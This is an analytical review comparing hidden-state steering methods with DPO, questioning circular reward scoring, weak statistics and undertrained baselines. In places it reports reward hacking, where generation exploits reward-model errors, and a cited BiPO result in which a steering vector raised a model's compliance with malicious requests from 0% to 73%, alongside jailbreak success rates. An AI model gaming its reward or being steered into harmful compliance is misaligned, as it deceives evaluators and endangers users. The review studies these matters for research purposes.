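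Average reward is a poor guide to what GPT-4 prefers, even within this paper. Controlled decoding, one of the rival methods, uses a reward model to help choose each token. On Vicuna, its average reward was 5.458, about 0.4 below the unedited model's, yet its win rate was higher (72.3% against 57.6%). On Falcon, a variant of controlled decoding got a higher reward than RE-Control (4.397 against 3.512) but a lower win rate (49.6% against 58.0%). RE-Control's lead over PPO in average reward is 0.125, smaller than either of these gaps, so it is weak evidence of which one a judge would choose.

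### Guiding and scoring with the same reward model

The reward comparison with DPO is also circular. The same reward model was used to score the value function's training data, help select RE-Control's settings, and calculate the average reward in the results. DPO never uses that model. PPO trains against a reward model, presumably the same one, so the comparison with PPO is less biased.

To see why this matters, treat the reward as $r=q+e$, where $q$ is the response's real quality and $e$ is the reward model's error, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and normally distributed, a response with reward $r$ has an expected quality of

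$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. A method that searches for high rewards then gets half a point of real quality for each point of reward, and the rest is error in its favour. A method that never consults the reward model has no particular reason to produce responses that the model overrates, so most of any reward it gains should be real.

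RE-Control raised Vicuna's average reward by 0.320 and DPO raised it by 0.154. If half of RE-Control's gain were error, its real gain would be 0.160 and the two methods would be about level; if more were error, DPO would be ahead. Nobody knows how much of the gain is error. DPO's gain may also contain some, because DPO and the reward model were trained on the same HH-RLHF labels and both could have picked up the labellers' quirks.

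When Kong and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps RE-Control takes per token, its GPT-4 win rate rose and then fell. They attributed the fall to reward hacking, in which the method produces text that earns a high reward without being good.

### RE-Control with independent judges

A better test scores all the methods with judges that played no part in the editing. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi et al., University of Technology Sydney, April 2026) did this. It reran RE-Control from its official code and trained DPO with LoRA, on both Vicuna-7B and Hermes 3 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The judges were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and each compared responses with the dataset's preferred ones on 1,000 test prompts. The paper also reports an average reward from UltraRM, the reward model that guided the edits, so it has both circular and independent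 scores for the same responses.

Ashrafi and colleagues were mainly interested in improving RE-Control, whose value function learns only from individual reward scores and ignores which of two responses people preferred. Their method, Pref-CTRL, adds two terms to the value function's training loss. The first is

$$-\log\sigma\left(V(s^{\mathrm{pref}})-V(s^{\mathrm{rej}})\right),$$

where $s^{\mathrm{pref}}$ and $s^{\mathrm{rej}}$ are the hidden states at the end of the preferred and rejected responses. It has the same logistic form as DPO's loss and trains the value function to rank the preferred response higher. The second term penalises the squared difference between the values of the preferred response and of the model's own finished response. This discourages the value function from giving the model's own text extreme scores that the edits could then chase.

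The table gives the average win rate across the three judges, with UltraRM's average reward in brackets.

| Model and dataset | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, SHP | 66.3 (−2.342) | 62.3 (−2.652) | 65.7 (−2.454) |
| Hermes, SHP | 76.1 (−2.153) | 71.8 (−2.303) | 72.7 (−2.166) |
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | 85.1 (−5.591) | 80.2 (−5.408) | 81.0 (−5.288) |
| Hermes, HH-RLHF | 80.4 (−4.297) | 80.9 (−4.321) | 81.2 (−4.268) |

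The third row, which uses the same base model and dataset as Kong and colleagues' comparison with DPO, shows how circular scoring can change the ranking. UltraRM, which guided the edits, ranks both hidden-state methods above DPO. But all three judges rank DPO first, and GPT-5.1 scores it 7.9 points above RE-Control. On SHP, however, UltraRM also ranks DPO first.

Over all 12 combinations of model, dataset and judge, DPO beats RE-Control 11 times and Pref-CTRL 10 times. Its average lead is 3.2 points over RE-Control and 1.8 over Pref-CTRL. The edits lead in the last row only because of the DeepSeek judge, which gives RE-Control 84.0 and DPO 78.7, while the other two judges rate DPO higher. A 3-point gap on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance, and the three judges' scores aren't independent because they rate the same responses. But GPT-5.1 rates DPO above both kinds of edit in all four rows,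 which is harder to dismiss.

The rerun may have been a little unfair to RE-Control. Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 gradient steps per token throughout, while Kong and colleagues chose 30 for Vicuna on HH-RLHF and 50 for Vicuna on SHP. Ashrafi and colleagues also set the value function's learning rate to a tenth of the original. RE-Control might have done better with its original settings, especially since too many steps are known to hurt it.

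Ashrafi and colleagues didn't give DPO special treatment either. They report one DPO configuration, nearly the same as Kong and colleagues used, with the same $\beta$ and number of steps but a learning rate five times higher. The higher rate may partly explain why DPO looks stronger here, which would mean that Kong and colleagues' run was undertrained.

Ashrafi and colleagues write that Pref-CTRL "matches the performance of a strong fine-tuned baseline such as DPO", though "comes close to" would be fairer. Pref-CTRL trails DPO by 1.8 points on average, which is within a 3-point margin, but by more than 3 points in two of the four rows. The results also omit the unedited models, so we can't tell how much of DPO's improvement the edits captured. If the unedited Hermes model already won 70% of its SHP comparisons, a deficit of 3.4 points would be more than half of DPO's gain.

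Pref-CTRL scores higher than RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, usually by about a percentage point or less. The paper marks 11 of these improvements as statistically significant, including one from 53.5% to 53.7%. A difference of two wins in 1,000 would not be significant in any sensible test on wins and losses. The test may have used the judges' scores out of ten instead.

### What AISP adds

Kanai and colleagues also use RE-Control as a baseline in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, which introduces a method called AISP. AISP adds random noise to the last hidden state before the output layer at every token, generates 32 responses this way, and scores them with a reward model. It then shifts the noise toward the values that produced high-scoring responses and tries again. After 32 rounds, it returns the best of the 1,024 responses.

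The natural comparison for RE-Control is best-of-1,024 sampling, which generates 1,024 ordinary responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. RE-Control got a lower average reward in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and reward model. This doesn't count much against RE-Control, because it generates only one response instead of choosing the best of 1,024.

Kanai and colleagues' RE-Control run on Llama 3 also looks suspicious. It scored −9.28 on SHP, while Kong and colleagues, using the same reward model, reported −4.39 for RE-Control and −4.64 without editing. The two groups' results on Vicuna were much closer, at −5.67 and −5.38. They may have used different versions of Llama 3, or the settings may not have transferred.

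AISP's own results are more informative about circularity. UltraRM scored the final outputs in every setting, but a different reward model, Eurus, guided the search in half of them. AISP's average lead over best-of-1,024 was 0.53 when UltraRM also guided the search and 0.20 when Eurus did. Some of that drop may be because Eurus is a worse guide, but it is roughly what one would expect if much of the original lead came from exploiting UltraRM's errors.

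On HH-RLHF, with UltraRM as the reward model, AISP got higher rewards than best-of-1,024 sampling for both Llama 3 and Vicuna, but GPT-4 preferred the two methods' responses equally often in each case.

Kanai and colleagues ran neither PPO nor DPO, so we don't know whether AISP matches either. Only Kong and colleagues compared any of these edits directly with PPO, and they used one PPO run on one model.

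### PaLRS on maths and code

PaLRS is a much simpler edit that uses no value function or reward model. La Cava and Tagarelli released it in September 2025 and published it at IJCAI 2026. They compute candidate difference vectors from 100 preference pairs and keep the one that points most strongly along the average hidden state of the chosen responses. They rescale this vector to the length of that average, multiply it by the steering strength $\alpha$, and add it at one layer. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the edit is a fifth as long as the average chosen state.

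One vector was made from maths preferences and another from coding preferences. They were tested on GSM8K, a maths test, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and compared with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model.

The table below gives the percentage of problems solved. La Cava and Tagarelli report most of PaLRS's leads over DPO and SimPO as percentages, so the third column of scores is calculated from those leads. The GSM8K score in that column is based on the assumption that the reported lead is over whichever of the two methods scored higher.

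| Test and model | Starting model | DPO or SimPO, whichever is better | PaLRS | PaLRS's gain over start, in points (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 41 | 7 (20.1%) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 62 | about 62 | 70 | 8 (13.5%) |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 72 | about 74 | 82 | 9 (13.1%) |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 45 | about 41 | 53 | 8 (18.4%) |
| GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B | 75 | about 76 | 77 | 3 (3.7%) |
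| HumanEval, Llama 1B | 38 | 43 | 48 | 10 (26.3%) |
| HumanEval, Llama 3B | 60 | 61 | 67 | 7 (11.7%) |
| HumanEval, Llama 8B | 78 | 80 | 80 | 2 (2.6%) |
| HumanEval, Mistral 7B | 15 | 18 | 23 | 8 (53.3%) |
| HumanEval, OLMo 2 7B | 52 | 55 | 60 | 8 (15.4%) |

(The GSM8K scores are rounded, so some gains differ by a point from the scores beside them.)

The reported percentage gains are relative to the starting score, which makes them look bigger and makes the comparison between models misleading. On HumanEval, Mistral's 53.3% gain and OLMo's 15.4% gain are both 8 points. PaLRS gains about 7 points on average on each test. If those gains are real, they would still be excellent for a method that uses 100 preference pairs and a few seconds of computation.

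### How the best settings were found

La Cava and Tagarelli used small versions of the benchmarks, with questions selected to predict the full score. HumanEval appears to have been cut to 100 problems, because every reported percentage is a whole number, so PaLRS's gains there amount to between 2 and 10 more problems solved.

La Cava and Tagarelli treat any gain consistently above 2% as real, because the reduced benchmarks have an average estimation error of up to 2%. But that figure is the error in predicting a model's full score from a small test, and it doesn't account for trying many settings and reporting the best.

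According to the PaLRS supplement, a grid search over many settings chose the token position, layer, $\alpha$ and random seed. The seed determines which 100 preference pairs go into the vector, and the search chose a different seed for each of the ten combinations of model and task. So PaLRS needs 100 pairs to build each vector, but finding a good set meant searching over several. If steering changed ten answers in a hundred at random, the best of twenty settings would gain about six points by luck.

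La Cava and Tagarelli don't say in the supplement which questions they used to score the search. They advise tuning $\alpha$ on a held-out part of the preference data, but they don't say that they did this. If they chose the best settings using the benchmark questions, the results in the table are too high by an unknown amount.

Testing each vector on the other task doesn't settle whether the vectors carry maths or coding preferences or whether the search selected settings that happened to score well on each benchmark. The coding vectors change GSM8K scores by between −5 and +4 points, and the maths vectors change HumanEval scores by between −4 and +3. In both cases the average change is close to zero, compared with about 7 points on the intended task. Either explanation would produce this pattern. OLMo's results are harder to reconcile with the first, since the coding vector improved its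 maths score by more than the maths vector did.

### The DPO and SimPO runs

La Cava and Tagarelli rightly let DPO and SimPO use more data than PaLRS, which used 100 pairs. They trained each method on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and reported whichever amount gave the best benchmark score, so DPO and SimPO had a small selection advantage of their own.

However, DPO hardly trained on any of it. The batch sizes and number of passes through the data given in the supplement work out at about 10 weight updates with 100 pairs, 16 with 1,000 and 39 with 10,000. Around half of those updates were warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising to its full value, and that value was low, between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $9\times10^{-7}$. By contrast, Kong et al. and Ashrafi et al. compared RE-Control with DPO runs that lasted 10,000 updates and covered about 160,000 pairs.

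La Cava and Tagarelli say they chose low learning rates to stop the model drifting too far from its starting point, and cite published recommendations for their settings. Those settings may be reasonable for a long run, but with only 39 updates there is a good chance the model never moves far enough to learn the task.

The scores fit this explanation. On GSM8K, the better rival matched the untouched Llama 3B and scored about 4 points below the untouched Mistral. SimPO used learning rates 2 to 11 times higher than DPO's and a much shorter warm-up. On HumanEval, it did at least as well as DPO on every model. SimPO might be better suited to these tasks, but undertraining is the more obvious explanation. A few DPO runs with higher learning rates or more passes through the data would have settled the question.

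DPO also had less to add because four of the five starting models had already had some form of preference training. One of them, OLMo, had been through both DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The fifth, Mistral, had only had supervised fine-tuning. For the other four, the experiment tests which method adds more to a finished model, but it can't show that PaLRS could replace the RLHF or DPO they had already received.

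### Was PaLRS "consistently superior"?

La Cava and Tagarelli conclude that PaLRS is a "consistently superior alternative" to DPO and SimPO, "never underperforming". In their results, it won eight of the ten comparisons and tied with SimPO in the other two (Llama 1B on GSM8K and Llama 8B on HumanEval). "Never underperforming" is therefore accurate for the best settings, but "consistently superior" slightly overstates the results.

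Each lead is also weak evidence on its own. On HumanEval, PaLRS beat SimPO by 5 problems on three models and by 6 on another. Even if PaLRS solved every problem that SimPO solved and 5 more, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time under a sign test. Three of the GSM8K leads are larger, at roughly 8 to 12 problems. Together, the results would be good evidence that PaLRS beat these particular runs if La Cava and Tagarelli had fixed the settings in advance.

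They also tested PaLRS on five benchmarks outside maths and code, to check whether it damaged other abilities. Most scores barely changed, though the maths vector lowered Llama 3B's score on a common-sense test from 78 to 73. The comparison with DPO and SimPO covers only maths and code, so we can't tell from it whether PaLRS does less damage than either method.

None of this measures whether people prefer the steered model's answers. A program can mark maths and code, so those results don't depend on a judge's tastes. But GSM8K scoring checks only the final number. In one of the paper's examples of improved maths, a dentist drills 4 of James's 30 teeth and caps 7 more teeth than he drills, and the model must find the percentage he fixes. The right method is to add 4 and 11 to get 15, or 50%. The steered model instead subtracts both numbers from 30, which gives the number of teeth the dentist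 left alone. That number is also 15, so the answer counts as correct.

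## Do small trained interventions match DPO?

PaLRS computes its edit by averaging hidden states, without training. Other methods also keep the model frozen but train the edit on preference pairs, with a loss much like DPO's. Training takes more compute than averaging, but it fits the edit to what changes the model's output, and developers can still remove the edit.

The most direct test of this idea is Direct Hidden-State Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026. Their method, CAST, came within half a point of a DPO model on one summarisation test, which is impressive for an edit to eight attention heads. This doesn't show that CAST matches DPO, because they downloaded their DPO models instead of training them on the same data as CAST, and because CAST can go from beating DPO to losing badly when the metric or the edited tokens change.

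### How CAST finds the components to edit

Each layer of a transformer contains a few dozen attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens and add it to the hidden state. Some of these additions make the preferred answer more likely and others make it less likely. Zhang and colleagues measure each component's effect by zeroing its output:

$$\Delta_i(x)=C(x)-C_{i\to 0}(x).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's score for the preferred answer to prompt $x$ minus its score for the alternative, and $C_{i\to 0}(x)$ is the same difference with component $i$ zeroed. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the component helps the preferred answer.

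In one example, a passage states that Kering owns Arsenal football club, which contradicts what the model learned in training. The preferred answer is "Kering", as in the passage, and Llama 3 8B gives it. Attention layer 30 adds 1.8 to Kering's lead over the other answer, while attention layer 1 subtracts 6.8. In 283 of 300 such questions, at least one layer raised the preferred answer's lead by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO training changed these effects a great deal, but 11 of the 32 layers still lowered the preferred answer's lead on average.

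Zhang and colleagues use these measurements to decide where to put CAST's controllers. They first pick the layers with the strongest effects in each direction, then measure every attention head in those layers. For most tasks, they train controllers on the top eight heads. For summarisation, they train a separate controller on each of 16 heads, try each one on 40 posts, and keep eight after people look through the summaries.

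The causal measurements seem to identify useful heads. In a separate summarisation experiment with GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, controllers on heads chosen this way won 54.6% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while controllers on three random sets of heads won between 45% and 51%. But a simpler method, which picks the heads whose states best distinguish good answers from bad ones, did better on question answering with Llama 3 8B (85.6% against 78.6%). In a sentiment test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the random sets also did better than the heads chosen by causal measurement.

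### CAST's version of the DPO loss

For each preference pair, CAST minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\left(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\right)-\left(s_0(y_w)-s_0(y_l)\right)\right]\right),$$

plus a small penalty on the size of the controllers. Here $s_\theta$ is a response's score with the controllers on, and $s_0$ is its score with them off. If $s$ were the total log-probability of the response, this would be exactly DPO's loss.

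For summaries, CAST uses the average log-probability per token instead, which makes the loss much harder to satisfy. At the summarisation setting of $\beta = 0.5$, DPO needs a gap of 4 over the whole response to reach an implied preference of 88%. CAST needs a gap of 4 per token, or 120 over a pair of 30-token summaries. The loss therefore does little to stop the model from moving too far, so CAST relies on few parameters, short training, and a steering strength $\alpha$ that Zhang and colleagues choose after training.

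One trained version edits the hidden states of all prompt and response tokens. The other edits only those of the prompt tokens, but this still influences the response because later tokens draw on the altered states.

### The main comparison

The comparison covers two tasks. In ConFiQA, the model must answer a question using a passage that contradicts its training, as in the Arsenal example. One metric is the share of 2,048 questions for which the output contains the right answer. The other, exact match, requires the output to be only the right answer.

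In TL;DR, the model summarises a Reddit post. A DeepSeek model compares each summary with one written by a person, once in each order to cancel out any bias towards whichever summary comes first or second. The score is the percentage of wins over 512 posts. LION is a version of Llama 3 8B from a study of alignment training.

| Test and model | Starting model | DPO | CAST, all tokens | CAST, prompt only | BiPO | LoReFT |
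|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama 3 8B: answer occurs | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.93 | 82.52 | 81.98 | 82.96 |
| ConFiQA, Llama 3 8B: exact match | 3.71 | 43.99 | 0.00 | 64.65 | 70.80 | 52.05 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2 7B: answer occurs | 39.26 | 79.30 | 82.96 | 66.75 | 84.91 | 89.94 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2 7B: exact match | 0.15 | 3.86 | 16.31 | 24.95 | 75.15 | 77.25 |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 44.43 | 62.11 | 61.72 | 52.83 | 51.86 | 47.07 |
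| TL;DR, LION | 71.39 | 84.67 | 79.10 | 82.81 | 78.03 | 67.48 |

Both versions of CAST improve on the starting model in every row, except for the 0.00 for exact match. Each version beats DPO in two of the six rows. Picking the better version for each row raises that to three, but a developer has to choose one version before deployment.

### Summarisation

CAST's best summarisation result against DPO is on GPT-J, where editing all tokens achieves 98% of DPO's improvement over the starting model and editing only the prompt achieves 48%. On LION the order reverses, with 58% for all tokens and 86% for the prompt alone. Choosing to edit all tokens on LION because that worked better on GPT-J would leave CAST 5.6 points behind DPO (95% interval 2.9 to 8.3).

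Even the better version of CAST for each model does not meet the standard for matching DPO with a 3-point margin. On GPT-J the difference is −0.4 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 3.1. On LION it is −1.9, with an interval from −4.7 to 1.1. CAST would pass on GPT-J with a 4-point margin and on both models with a 5-point margin, so it fails narrowly and might pass in a larger test. But the intervals are slightly too favorable to CAST, because they aren't adjusted for choosing the better of two versions after seeing the scores.

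The intervals also account only for variation from the choice of test posts. Zhang and colleagues trained each controller with a single random seed, so how much the scores vary between training runs is unknown. They chose $\alpha$ on 40 posts, where the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 8 points, so a more careful choice might have helped CAST.

### Answering from the passage

On ConFiQA with Llama 3 8B, how CAST compares with DPO depends on the metric. Both versions of CAST trail DPO by 6 to 7 points on whether the answer occurs. On exact match, the version that edits only prompt tokens beats DPO by 20.7 points, but the version that edits all tokens scores zero.

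The version that scored zero on exact match still includes the right answer in 82% of its outputs, but it always adds more text. When the right answer is "Jane Conrad", for example, it writes "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist", which counts as an occurrence but not as an exact match. Exact match on this test therefore mostly measures whether the model replies with a bare name. The DPO version of Qwen2 7B shows the same pattern, with the right answer in 79% of outputs and an exact match in only 4%.

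Short answers have some value, but this comparison favours CAST. Zhang and colleagues chose CAST's strength, $\alpha$, for ConFiQA partly to produce short answers, using a formula that rewarded exact answers of up to 48 characters and penalised long outputs, whereas they used the DPO models unchanged. Asking the DPO models to reply with only the name might close much of the gap.

Checking whether the answer appears in the output is a better measure of following the passage, but it also counts outputs that name the right answer only to reject it. For example, one model wrote that Tim Story "did not direct" the 2001 *Planet of the Apes* when the passage said that he did. On this measure, CAST beats DPO only on Qwen2 7B with all tokens edited, by 3.7 points (interval 2.1 to 5.3). If CAST edits only the prompt, it loses by 12.6 points.

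### Sentiment and distance from the starting model

In the third task, GPT-2-large, a much older and smaller model, continues IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier scores each continuation from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also measure the KL divergence from the starting model, because a method is less useful if it gets positive reviews by distorting the model's language.

DPO reaches a score of 0.860 at a KL of 0.0183. CAST reaches the same score at a KL of about 0.0166, or 9% less, over 2,048 prompts. BiPO and LoReFT do not reach that score at any strength tested. Comparing KL at the same score is better than comparing a single score per method, since it shows how much KL each improvement requires.

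The comparison favors CAST, though. Zhang and colleagues tested it at ten strengths and drew a curve through the results, but they plotted DPO as a single point, from one downloaded model. Training with several values of $\beta$ could produce a similar curve for DPO, and another setting might well have reached 0.860 at a lower KL. Zhang and colleagues also give no interval for the 9% difference. The result is good evidence that CAST achieves its score without a large distortion, but weak evidence that it is more efficient than DPO.

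### Comparing with downloaded DPO models

Zhang and colleagues describe CAST as reaching "DPO-competitive operating points", meaning that with some combination of settings, such as a strength and a choice of tokens, CAST scores about as well as a particular DPO model. This comparison helps someone decide whether to download that DPO model or train a controller. It doesn't show that CAST does as well as DPO when both are trained on the same preference pairs, because Zhang and colleagues never trained a model with DPO.

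It is unclear whether the differences in training data favour CAST or DPO. For ConFiQA, CAST trained on only 240 pairs. The DPO models for that task come from Context-DPO, which was designed to make models follow the passage, and may well have had far more data. If so, CAST's results are impressive for so few pairs. For TL;DR, however, CAST trained on 8,192 pairs of summaries, while the LION models come from a study of general alignment and may have had little or no training on summary preferences. In that case, CAST's 2-point loss to a general-purpose DPO model on the task CAST was trained for would be a weaker result.

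Running DPO on those 8,192 pairs, from the same starting models, would have answered the question. This would have been a small training job by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues already had the data and the evaluation.

Adding CAST to DPO models also improved results in some tests. The controllers were trained on the starting model and moved to the DPO model without retraining, with only $\alpha$ adjusted. On TL;DR with GPT-J, editing all tokens raised DPO's score from 62.1 to 68.6 (the interval for the gain was 3.5 to 9.5 points). On LION, the better version raised DPO's score from 84.7 to 87.0, which could be due to chance. On ConFiQA, editing all tokens raised the share of outputs with the right answer from 79.3% to 89.3% with Qwen2 7B but made no difference with Llama 3 8B.

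The gains from adding CAST to DPO models are a practical reason to be interested in it, even if CAST alone doesn't match DPO. They are also a sign that some of these DPO models had room to improve. If a small edit can add 6 points to the GPT-J model, a better DPO run might have done so too, and coming within half a point of the original DPO model would be weaker evidence that CAST matches DPO. The natural control would have been more DPO training on CAST's own pairs. Without it, the gains could come from the extra data instead of from editing hidden states.

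Controllers trained directly on the DPO models did worse on TL;DR than the transferred ones, with a best score of 64.0 on GPT-J compared with 68.6. This is surprising because they were trained on the model they would be used with. Each run used only one seed, so the difference may just be noise.

### BiPO and LoReFT

BiPO and LoReFT, the other two hidden-state methods in the comparison, beat both DPO and CAST on both ConFiQA metrics with Qwen2 7B, and they beat DPO by more than 70 points on exact match. They are much weaker on TL;DR, where BiPO gets about half of DPO's improvement on LION and 42% of it on GPT-J. LoReFT gets 15% of DPO's improvement on GPT-J and makes the starting model worse on LION.

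BiPO optimises a single steering vector $v$ with a loss taken from DPO. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start with pairs of complete responses, one showing the target behaviour ($r_T$) and one showing the opposite ($r_O$). At each step they choose a direction $d$ of $+1$ or $-1$ at random and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r_T\mid q,\,dv)}{\pi(r_T\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi(r_O\mid q,\,dv)}{\pi(r_O\mid q)}\right]\right),$$

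where $\pi(r\mid q,dv)$ is the probability of response $r$ to question $q$ when the model runs with $dv$ added at one layer. When $d$ is $+1$, training makes the target behaviour more likely. When $d$ is $-1$, it makes the opposite behaviour more likely under $-v$. One vector can then push the model either way, and its length sets how hard.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues compare BiPO with two methods that average hidden states, not with DPO. When they tried to make Llama 2 7B comply with malicious requests, adding the vector optimised by BiPO raised the success rate from 0% to 73%, while both averaged vectors left it at 0%. Subtracting the BiPO vector cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 16% to 0%. The BiPO vectors for four personality traits barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These results suggest that BiPO is a good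 way to strengthen or weaken a single trait, which is a narrower task than DPO's.

ConFiQA requires the model to rely on the passage over its memory on every question, so adding the same vector each time is a reasonable solution. In TL;DR, a good summary depends on the post, and a fixed vector can't adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues made a similar distinction when they designed CAST. It uses constant vectors for ConFiQA and, for TL;DR, low-rank matrices whose output depends on the hidden state.

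LoReFT's edit does depend on the hidden state, so something else must explain its poor TL;DR scores. Wu and colleagues proposed LoReFT in 2024 as a general replacement for methods like LoRA. Its standard loss trains the model to reproduce good responses without using the rejected ones, so its training is closer to SFT than to DPO. Zhang and colleagues kept that loss, so their comparison tests LoReFT as it is usually trained and provides little evidence about how the same edit would perform with a preference loss.

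Zhang and colleagues also tuned LoReFT less on TL;DR, the summarisation task where it did badly. They tried eight sets of layers for each ConFiQA model, but on TL;DR they tried one set for GPT-J and two for LION. For CAST on TL;DR, they used 16 candidate heads and a human review. CAST's lead over LoReFT in summarisation is probably real, since it is over 10 points on each model with the better version, but more tuning of LoReFT might have reduced it.

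### FSRL and the danger of matching the loss

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to train an edit. Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) present in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, adds a small network at one layer of a frozen model. For each token, the network reads the hidden state and outputs one number $z$ per SAE feature. FSRL then shrinks each number toward zero:

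$$v=\mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z|-\tau,\,0).$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 0.3, a value of 0.2 becomes 0 and leaves its feature unchanged, 0.5 becomes 0.2 and strengthens its feature, and −0.5 becomes −0.2 and weakens its feature. The SAE's decoder converts the result into a change to the hidden state. The trained networks alter between 58 and 95 features per token on average. FSRL learns its changes by gradient descent, whereas DSPA looks them up in a table of averages.

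Despite the "RL" in its name, FSRL trains on fixed preference pairs with the SimPO loss. Ferrao and colleagues used UltraFeedback and two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared FSRL with training all the weights on the same loss. They trained the 2B baseline themselves and took the 9B baseline from SimPO's creators. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the benchmark, corrected for answer length and with Gemini as the judge.

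| Model | Version | SimPO loss (lower is better) | GSM8K (maths) | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Starting model | 6.99 | 53.45 | 8.48 |
| | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 4.40 | not reported |
| | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Starting model | 6.09 | 75.73 | 34.71 |
| | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 77.78 | not reported |
| | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

FSRL roughly matches full fine-tuning on the loss, but the resulting models perform very poorly. It achieves 92% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on the 2B model and beats full fine-tuning on the 9B model. However, the 9B FSRL model lost nearly every AlpacaEval comparison and solved no maths problems. When asked about actors who started on Broadway, an FSRL model produced a list with invented names, stray Korean and Japanese characters, and no spaces between words.

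The SimPO loss measures whether the model assigns a higher likelihood to the chosen response in a dataset than to the rejected one. A model can rank two finished responses correctly and still be unable to write a sentence. SimPO has no reference model to penalise large changes, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that FSRL pushed some features to extreme values as a result. Most of the apparent improvement in preferences came from changes to features for style and formatting, such as punctuation and layout. Switching off these changes in the 2B model raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63.

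Small design choices can determine whether the model keeps its maths ability. An earlier 2B version, with a different SAE and no rule against negative feature values, had almost the same loss (2.60) but still solved 44% of the maths problems. A developer could not have used the loss to choose between the two versions.

Full SimPO training also cut the 2B baseline's maths score, from 53 to 4, so FSRL's slightly higher score is not much of an achievement. The 9B baseline kept its maths ability, which makes it the better comparison, and FSRL does not match it. Ferrao and colleagues say they intend FSRL as a tool for studying preference training, not as a competitor to it, and their results support that description.

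They also tested fixed vectors made by averaging on the 2B model. The best one reduced the loss only to 5.39. They argue that any fixed vector, including BiPO's, has too little capacity for data as varied as UltraFeedback. They didn't run BiPO, but its weak summarisation results are consistent with this argument.

### Feature-level Preference Optimization

FSRL's collapse is a reason to limit how far training can move a model's features. Feature-level Preference Optimization (FPO) does this, but it trains the model's own weights, so it is a variant of DPO more than a small intervention. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, minimise $-\log\sigma(u)$ with

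$$u=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta.$$

The first two terms compare the responses by average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. The margin $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same comparison under the reference model. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the strongest SAE features have moved from their values in the reference model. It grows when the features for the rejected response move, which discourages training from widening the gap between the responses by damaging how the model processes bad answers. Yin and colleagues compute the reference values once and store them, so they don't have to keep the reference model in memory.

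This comparison with DPO is more closely matched than Zhang and colleagues'. Every method started from the same SFT model and trained for one pass through UltraFeedback, with the same batch size and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Yin and colleagues took settings such as $\beta$ from the original papers where they could and searched for the rest. GPT-4 Turbo compared FPO's answers with each other method's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that FPO won, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, and TDPO-2 is a version of DPO with a penalty on changes to each token's probabilities.

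| FPO against | Gemma 2 2B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 2B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 |

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025) reports in its abstract an "above 5% absolute improvement in win rate" over state-of-the-art baselines. The only result that matches this figure is an uncorrected AlpacaEval score of 55.1 against SFT on the 2B model. Against DPO, the paper's method, FPO, is never more than 1.7 points above an even split. With 805 prompts, a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side, so the DPO comparisons are statistical ties.

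The ties are also between models that preference training had barely improved. On the 9B model, FPO beat the SFT model it started from in only 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, which could be chance. If the SFT, DPO and FPO models are all about equally good, comparing them is weak evidence about which method works better. The shared learning rate may have been too low, or one pass through the data too short, for any of the methods to improve the model much. The 2B results are more informative because FPO improved somewhat on SFT there.

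Yin and colleagues also used the feature term to control particular behaviours, which ordinary DPO cannot do directly. When they held features linked to harmful content in place during training, jailbreak attacks on the 2B model succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 30% without the constraint. Holding safety features in place instead raised the attack success rate to 80%.

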